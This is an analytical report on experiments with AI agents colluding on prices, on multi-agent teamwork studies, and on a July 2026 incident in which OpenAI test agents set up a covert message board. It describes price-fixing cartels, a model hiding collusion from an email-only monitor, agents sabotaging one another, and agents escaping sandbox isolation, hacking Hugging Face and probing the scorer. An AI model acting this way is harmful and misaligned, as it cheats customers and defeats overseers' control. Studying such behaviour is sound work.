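Economists often measure the result with an index:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the game with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and the agents' average profit was 27.19. Profit would be 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the index is (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43.

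The result would have looked more dramatic if judged by prices alone. The GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average, and two sellers who both held that price would each earn about 32.5, for an index of 0.89. The agents earned much less, so their prices must have differed from each other or swung between rounds or runs.

### From learning algorithms to language models

The modern line of experiments began in 2020, when Emilio Calvano and colleagues set two simple learning programs against each other in this market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each price will earn in the long run and updates the estimate after every round. Given enough time, they kept prices above the competitive level and responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds. Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, because the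 programs need a long and costly training period and, as Fish and colleagues point out, rivals can easily exploit them.

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment with GPT-4, a language model that was already trained before it set any prices, using data from late 2023 and early 2024. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw its costs, the last 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The researchers instructed it to maximise the user's long-run profit. They didn't mention colluding or punishing a rival, or tell it that the competitor was an AI. The two agents could affect each other only through prices.

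The researchers tried two versions of the prompt, each in 21 runs. The first told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second also encouraged exploration, including risky options, and reminded the agent that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both produced prices above the competitive level. The average profit was close to the monopoly level with the first prompt and 28.62, an index of about 0.55, with the second. When the researchers asked, agents given the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the second prompt was not new information.

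This sensitivity makes the results hard to generalise, and so do the differences between models. Newer models do not necessarily collude more in this game. GPT-5.2 reached only 0.43 with the first prompt, under which GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profits.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents impatient by adding to the second prompt that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 against 1.689. They present this as a sign that high prices are robust, since impatience should weaken collusion. But they didn't specify how impatient the agents should be, and by the calculation above, even a seller that valued profit in the next round half as much as profit in this one would have no reason to cut its price. Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly and when the two products differed in quality.

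### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the prices in the plans the agents wrote. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of the 239 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt, which led to higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so the researchers tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead, it fell by 0.038. The written plans therefore influence prices, but the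 effect is small and explicit worries about price wars were rare, so those worries can explain only part of the gap between 1.47 and what the agents charged.

The evidence that agents punished each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on its rival's price in the previous round. If the rival had charged 0.10 less, an agent with the first prompt charged about 0.01 less, and one with the second prompt about 0.002 less. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition. A seller that cared only about the current round would charge about 0.04 less for every 0.10 its rival's price fell, since its best price would drop from 1.66 to 1.47 if its rival went from 1.92 to 1.47.

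A reaction this mild would also not deter a seller from cutting its price. If the estimates for the first prompt are right, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would eventually lead its rival to cut by about 0.05. Even then, the seller would earn about 39 a round, up from 33.8. The agents may have reacted more sharply to large cuts than these averages suggest. If they did not, they were keeping prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would not have started.

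### Price floors and penny matching

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in 2026 with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents had a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

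Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what everyone was charging. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but sellers with identical costs that compete as hard as they can will also end up charging the same price, very near 10. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing how far above 10 the shared price was, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that figure.

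The explicit price floors are much harder to explain by similarity between the agents. Copies of one model may well start with the same idea about pricing, as they do with project names and story titles, but agreeing on a minimum price involves a proposal, a reply and a change in what the sellers charge. Similar agents can also fail to collude. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same moment, which ruined everyone's score.

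In theory, collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, because each seller has more to gain by cheating and is harder to watch. Ghaemi writes that agents' coordination on prices is stable with two sellers and hard to sustain with five or more. But for this Ghaemi cites the 1,000-agent study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in which agents chose between letters rather than setting prices. Anthropic's range of three to eight sellers is more relevant, though Anthropic reports no difference by group size.

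### An auction with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which three buyers submitted bids and three sellers submitted asks over eight rounds. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between their bid and ask. All six traders were language models instructed to maximise their own profit. They also had a messaging system, and the prompt explained how to use it but did not suggest a purpose or require them to write anything.

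Sellers running on each of the 13 models at least sometimes proposed minimum prices to each other. Some also took turns winning sales. One GPT-4o seller wrote to another, "This round: you set 71, I set 70", so that the writer would win the sale, with the roles reversed in the next round. OpenAI's o3 scored the logs of each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36% and o3 itself at 51%.

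These percentages measure how incriminating another language model judged the messages to be. They do not show how far prices rose above a competitive level, which the collusion index measures, and a seller could get a high score by proposing a cartel that the others ignored. Some quoted messages do suggest that the talk affected prices. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that they had pushed prices from 66 to 83.

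The scoring also seems to have overstated collusion. When the organisers stopped sellers from writing to each other, a seller running on DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and "undercut others". The analyst model gave this 10 out of 10 as textbook collusion. It looks more like competition, with a seller offering a better price to win a customer.

The prompt may have encouraged misconduct without mentioning it. Each agent was told that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that a different system handled risk checks. A trader given those instructions could reasonably conclude that someone else was responsible for legal compliance. The write-up proposes adding an explicit ban on coordinating prices to test whether the agents would still collude.

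### Cartels among vending machines

The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Several agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They order stock, set prices and can email one another, and their instructions are to do whatever it takes to finish with as much money as possible.

Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in an experiment with AI-run vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". According to the website Claude World, it had recruited all three of its competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the cartel did not depend on every member being a copy of the same model.

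*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a later Claude model that considered in its reasoning whether it could be reported for "collusion". After noting that the simulation allows messages between competitors, it accepted the price-fixing proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, so the agreement changed what it did as well as what it wrote. When one member broke the agreement, Opus 4.8 also threatened a price war that only it and its partner could afford, much as the theory of repeated games predicts.

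Agents don't always keep such agreements. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on a run in which three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option, so Sol could hope to take most of the market by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin. It seems to have used the price-fixing agreement to beat its competitors.

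Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This gap is suggestive, but two equally collusive models would show one at least as large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

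Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed describes another case in which it refused a cartel invitation by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A monitor that read only the emails would have counted this as a refusal. If the plan worked, customers would have paid about the same as under an explicit deal.

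Anthropic has traced some of this conduct to training. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a summary of the model's release, says that training Opus 4.7 in business skills inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, so Anthropic changed that training for Opus 4.8. The change had drawbacks, since Opus 4.8 earned less and fell for more scams. Andon Labs found less price-fixing in Opus 4.8 and none of the earlier deception. The business training can't explain all of the conduct, because Opus 4.8 still joined cartels and other companies' models also form them.

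The better behaviour may also have depended on the test. Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it tended to cite the risk of being penalised, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" that the model reasons about how its outputs will be graded, though with only modest effects on behaviour. An agent that knows the drink sales are simulated may collude more than it would in a real shop, or less if it suspects it is being scored. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) raises the same caveat about a newer model that set an earnings record while inventing bids from suppliers.

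### German petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, researchers see prices but rarely the software that sets them. Fish and colleagues cite field studies including one by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) on petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred each station's adoption date from abrupt changes in how it set prices.

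After stations adopted the pricing software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software was just better at estimating what drivers would pay. If that were the reason, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors and at lone adopters in two-station markets.

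However, stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions across a whole brand to predict adoption at each of its stations, reasoning that a head office does not base such decisions on conditions at a single station. This makes it more credible that the software caused the rise, but does not show how. The programs might have learned to avoid undercutting each other, the owners might have set them to follow a rival's price, or one supplier might have sold similar software to competing stations. The software also predates today's language models, so the study is evidence about automated pricing in general.

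### Coordination, or the same policy found twice

Two sellers can arrive at the same high price without influencing each other. Each might tend to charge a large markup whatever the other does, perhaps because of business books in its training data. The agents in the main GPT-4 experiment sometimes charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92. This looks more like a habit or a mistake than effective collusion, because both sellers earn less above that price than at it.

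Fish and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by defining algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms arriving at prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. The habit would count under that definition. Many economists also require that each seller keep its price up because it expects a cut to provoke retaliation. Customers pay too much under either definition, but only the second requires the agents to take account of each other.

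In one robustness check, an agent with the first prompt faced one with the second, which tended to charge less. The first agent set lower prices than it did against a copy with its own prompt. Only the rival had changed, so the agents were not simply following a fixed habit. But a competitive seller would also lower its prices against a cheaper rival. The agent with the second prompt earned more than its opponent, so the first agent was not punishing it effectively.

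The experiments without messages therefore establish that agents influence each other through prices and that prices end up too high, but they show less clearly whether that influence causes the high prices. A good test would be to show each agent a recorded series of prices from a different run in place of its rival's real ones. If profits stayed just as high, the agents would not be relying on each other's reactions. In the experiments with messages, the price floors and threats show that the agents' influence on each other does cause the high prices, at least in the runs where prices then moved.

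These markets are far simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs omits many real-world complexities and covers a single time horizon. New sellers cannot enter, and customers follow a fixed formula. But firms are beginning to hand pricing decisions to AI. Fish and colleagues note that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

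None of the silent sellers violated its instructions, since their operators had asked for profit and got it. Customers lose, and competition law may offer them little help because, as Ghaemi observes, it usually depends on proving an intentional agreement. Even a conscientious shopkeeper might not notice anything wrong. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude, it replied that it would not, because collusion was illegal and unethical.

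## Experiments in which agents are told to work together

Agents in Anthropic's pricing game needed only three rounds to agree on minimum prices, but fixing a price takes little cooperation. For claims about powerful machine collectives to hold, agents would have to divide up a long job, combine what they find and achieve more together than apart, which is harder. When a developer has asked agents to coordinate, researchers don't need to establish whether the coordination is secret or permitted, and can measure how well the agents perform.

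The claim that agents achieve more together than apart can mean several things. A group may beat its average member but not its best one. A group of ten may also beat its best member only because it uses ten times as much computing. A stricter test compares the group's result with the best result from the same number of agents working separately.

### A search for software flaws

In August 2026 Anthropic compared two ways of using AI agents to find security flaws in open-source software. In the first, 45 agents shared a forum and could search anywhere in 15 projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all received the same prompt. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. In the second, agents worked independently, each searching an assigned section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while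 generating 27 million tokens (word fragments). The independent agents found 21 while generating 6.5 million.

The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, roughly three times the independent agents' 3.2. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories, and about half of the group's finds were outside them. Inside those directories, the group found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis, and because one of the two counts is only 21, luck could explain much of the remaining difference. The group's freedom to choose where to search therefore accounts for much of its lead. Measuring what the forum added would require giving independent agents the same freedom.

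Both searches found the same 12 flaws, and Anthropic concludes from this small overlap that the methods are largely complementary. Those 12 are a tiny share of what the group found, but more than half of what the independent agents found. The independent agents found only nine flaws that the group missed.

Agents in the group did build tools for themselves and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. Anderson reports a real example of agents benefiting from shared findings, in which OpenAI's agents used attacks that others had posted on their message board in July 2026. Searching for flaws is also an easy task for a group, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work.

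### Building software together

Anthropic next gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which take effect only once someone merges them into the main version.

Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Claude Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew.

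Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but largely by working on separate code. Anthropic measured code sharing by calculating how much of each file other agents had written, then averaging over an agent's files, with more weight on those it had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another would score about 0.17. The median agent on these two models had a low score, so the agents had little to conflict over. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

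A high merge rate can therefore mean that the agents coordinated well or that they hardly needed to coordinate. It also does not measure quality. Every model produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. Assigning the agents to specialist teams, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, analyzed 1,902 programming runs with up to 16 agents and also found no reliable benefit from naming a coordinator. However, they told only the coordinator about its role, so the result is weak evidence against leadership in general. The most informative failure was on an eight-step calculation in which each of eight agents was responsible for one step. All ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run, but the decision wasn't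 clearly part of either of the two steps it affected, and nobody made it.

### Pooling what each agent knows

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to test whether a group can combine facts that its members hold separately. The facts known to every member favour a wrong answer, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members, who don't know that their information differs.

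*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The group can see that North Hill is the best choice only if it combines these facts.

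In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Since success required a majority, four agents voting at random would have succeeded 31% of the time. Most of the models did about that well or worse, as one would expect if the agents followed the misleading facts they all had.

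Li, Naito and Shirado found a similar gap across 15 models from four other families. Groups scored 30.1%, while single agents with full information scored 80.7%. Larger groups did worse. People also have trouble with hidden profiles, and the researchers tested them on three of the tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
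| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The agents could use a fact once one of them had disclosed it, but they rarely sought facts that the others had. Simple rules for structuring the conversation improved results substantially, so part of the problem is behavior that developers can change.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which eight models were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it and sharing carried no penalty.

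*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of agents fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the researchers had told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Compromising also limited the damage a malicious member could do, so training agents to defer more readily could make a group easier to mislead.

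### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. It asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours each.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed to a resolution; and no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

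That figure describes how the runs ended, and the agents sometimes behaved much less peacefully before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic concludes that greater ability alone does not make a model more cooperative, since a more capable agent can also act forcefully sooner.

In many of the truces, the agents did what a manager would want. They explained the misunderstanding, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, though, they settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the other two gave up the task their users had set them, so the agents had coordinated successfully but under an agreement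 that no user had approved.

### Teams against single agents at equal compute

Teams of agents often look better than single agents because they use more computing. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams wrote better programs than one agent but cost three to seven times as much, enough for a single agent to have made several attempts.

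There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win at equal cost. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's members write on the basis of C. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so passing messages can lose information but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent fully uses everything it can see, and that the team has no other source of information. The second assumption fails when agents run their own experiments.

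Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each system the same limit on its reasoning text. At 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best team design averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. One team design outperformed the single agent when the researchers masked or replaced 70% of the material. This fits the theory, under which a single agent loses its advantage when it can't use the material well.

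Results on other tasks vary widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and design, matching the total number of steps. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where members could research different topics at once. On planning in the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent. Teams whose members could not communicate scored 70% lower, and teams that could communicate scored 39% to 50% lower. A single agent often made an item in three quick steps, which a team would split into separate jobs for looking up the recipe, checking the supplies and doing the work.

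Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task set. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls this threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service. They let the single agent generate unlimited text but capped each team's text at a level based on how much the single agent had used. Teams scored 28 percentage points lower on average than single agents, and did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. The team's design was partly responsible, because the coordinating agent planned without seeing the tool descriptions and its partner did not exactly follow about three-quarters of its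 orders to change records.

The best evidence that teams outperform separate agents comes from tasks in which a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on the small model Qwen3.8-27B on 12 such tasks, including speeding up code and writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The paper compared the best of 100 separate agents with the best of ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum and had no manager. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks.

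If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and a(N) grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, the calculation runs as follows.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Attempts | Predicted best |
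|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 |

The separate agents get more chances at a lucky result, but this doesn't make up for their lower average. The formula predicts a 13% advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. The formula is only a rough guide, though, and predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks.

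Wang and colleagues compared teams of ten agents with ten agents working separately for the same time, so any difference in score must come from what the agents shared. On the same task, the average team scored 79.0, and the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. The average team beat the best separate agent on eight of the 12 tasks. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted another agent's improved solution as their own within ten minutes.

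The same copying may explain why results did not keep improving as teams grew. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. Large teams tend to settle on one approach, whereas separate teams can try several. But the researchers ran only one to five teams at each of the larger sizes. The forum's index also showed large teams only the newest and unread posts, so with a better forum, results might keep improving up to a larger team size.

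Communication helps most when one agent's discovery changes what another should do next. Samway and colleagues gave coding agents a messaging tool and saw no improvement, because most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive the results anyway. In *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026), four agents exchanged messages while answering questions about large codebases. The team solved 62.1% of the questions when messages reached agents between steps, compared with 51.6% when agents had to stop work to receive them.

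Ren and colleagues also report that six solo attempts, at nearly the same cost as the full team, reached only 37.9%. This comparison is less convincing because they used the score from the best of six complete passes through the test. Questions that an agent solved only on other passes did not count, so the extra attempts had little chance to help.

### Whether agents are getting better at coordinating

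Groups of agents can outperform their individual members, even with the same resources. The advantage is clearest when agents can explore separately and a program can check whether a result is good. Groups usually don't outperform their members when the work must be done in order, or when one agent could hold all the relevant facts.

Newer models coordinate better in Anthropic's tests, but unevenly. Sonnet 5 was best at sharing code, while Mythos 5 was far ahead at pooling facts. Most of the improvement in the hidden-profile task came from a single model, so it is too early to call it a trend. Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

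Single agents are improving too, so better teamwork doesn't guarantee that teams will have a growing advantage over them. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams did little better than single agents on tasks that were easy for the model, but still clearly outperformed them on hard ones. The advantage of teams may therefore move to harder tasks as models improve.

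These experiments also do not suggest that adding agents is enough to make a group powerful. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single team's score fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Developers are trying to prevent large groups from settling on one idea too soon. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes a method in which each agent claims a numbered slot, looks at the approaches others have claimed and declares a different one before starting work.

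## The message board built by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Developers had asked the agents in those experiments to work together. But in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a place to leave each other messages and used it to organise joint projects. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk and colleagues, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI released a technical report the same day, along with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face had already given its own account of the attack. Unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, these investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their posts.

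### A security test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the full extent of its models' abilities.

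Some of the tasks are impossible because not every flaw can be exploited. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22%, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The sandboxes weren't supposed to give agents access to the internet or to each other, but all the agents installed software through the same internal server, and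 they could see and add to what it stored.

Agents had used this server to communicate before. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a file it needed, and more notes followed. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, and on 27 June staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using one during ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it two days later, which erased the messages. The company says the leaders handling that outage did not know about the board. Nobody had approved the agents' communication, but some people at OpenAI knew that it was possible.

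### From one request to 1,200 agents

The main board began with a stuck agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had worked out that the flaw in its program could not produce the flag, and had noticed other agents using the server. It reasoned that "Other agents may solve same or related tasks" and that it could leave messages for them. On the evening of 8 July it posted a line that named its task and the obstacle and ended with "SEEK_IDEA".

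Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Agents that OpenAI launched later also found the board, and one of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

More than one agent came up with the idea of leaving messages. Other agents had started a smaller board on the same server about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. Copies of one model facing similar obstacles had apparently found the same solution separately, which is correlated behaviour. The main board grew differently, because agents joined after reading what others had written. When replies arrived, PHASEONE10841 wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and did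 not fully recognise that its own post had prompted them.

The agents' similarity may also have helped them cooperate. The first request would mean little to an outsider, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. The exact number launched is secret, but if it was at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used the board were no more than 6% of the total.

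### Dividing up the work

Within four hours, the agents had a method for working out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Much of the work on the board over the next few days went into looking for a way around this check.

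About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of notes. After reading the notes, PHASEONE[big] decided not to inspect some code that PHASEONE10841 had already checked. A shared model or prompt can't explain that decision, because it depended on work only PHASEONE10841 had done.

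PHASEONE[big] then became a coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random from their records, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would mean that its plans had reached well over a hundred other agents.

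Excluding files, more than a third of the messages on the board were replies or similar messages to or from a named agent. In one exchange, an agent asked another for a tool it believed the other had made. The second agent answered that its tool was for a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work and listed the details it would need. This answer makes sense only as a response to that request.

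The board's mailboxes include an example of copying and a probable example of agents thinking alike. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent, responding to the same problem of an overlong main list, had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent inspected a mailbox, reasoned that it would adopt the "new convention" and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

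Wijk and colleagues counted how often agents used several of these conventions between 6 and 13 July. A message can appear in more than one row.

| Convention | Messages |
|---|---|
| Replies and similar messages to or from a named agent | 24,778 |
| Messages using mailboxes | 19,504 |
| Holds, vetoes, assignments, plans and similar | 3,810 |
| Messages with a digital signature | 429 |

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

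Agents that share files can easily undo each other's work. To prevent this, the agents began naming an "owner" for a shared item and posting HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. They could have been imitating how human teams talk, so it matters more whether these words changed what the agents did.

In one case, a team was keeping a modified test program in shared storage, and only an agent known as B was supposed to write to it. The program disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but was unsure whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the program missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the program only when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D and agreed not to write to the file.

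A veto also stopped one plan. An agent had found a way to send email from someone else's account and considered using it to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The first agent reasoned, "Clear VETO, do not email." Both agents were using a computer that the group had broken into, so the veto did not reflect any general respect for rules.

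Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Nineteen agents published public keys in under two and a half hours. Some checked signatures before acting, though at least one followed a signed instruction without checking it. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice too.

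### Agents that risked their own tasks

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could observe the scorer and then use what it had learned. To get around this, an agent called 49903 suggested that agents leave behind a small program that would report to the board what the scorer did. The agent leaving the program could not benefit and might fail if it made a mistake.

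Several agents tried this on 9 July and learned little. PHASEONE[big] later revived the project, telling other agents to recruit volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. On 11 July one volunteer, with technical help from at least half a dozen agents, reported the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The information was modest, but this is the clearest example of agents achieving something that none could have achieved alone.

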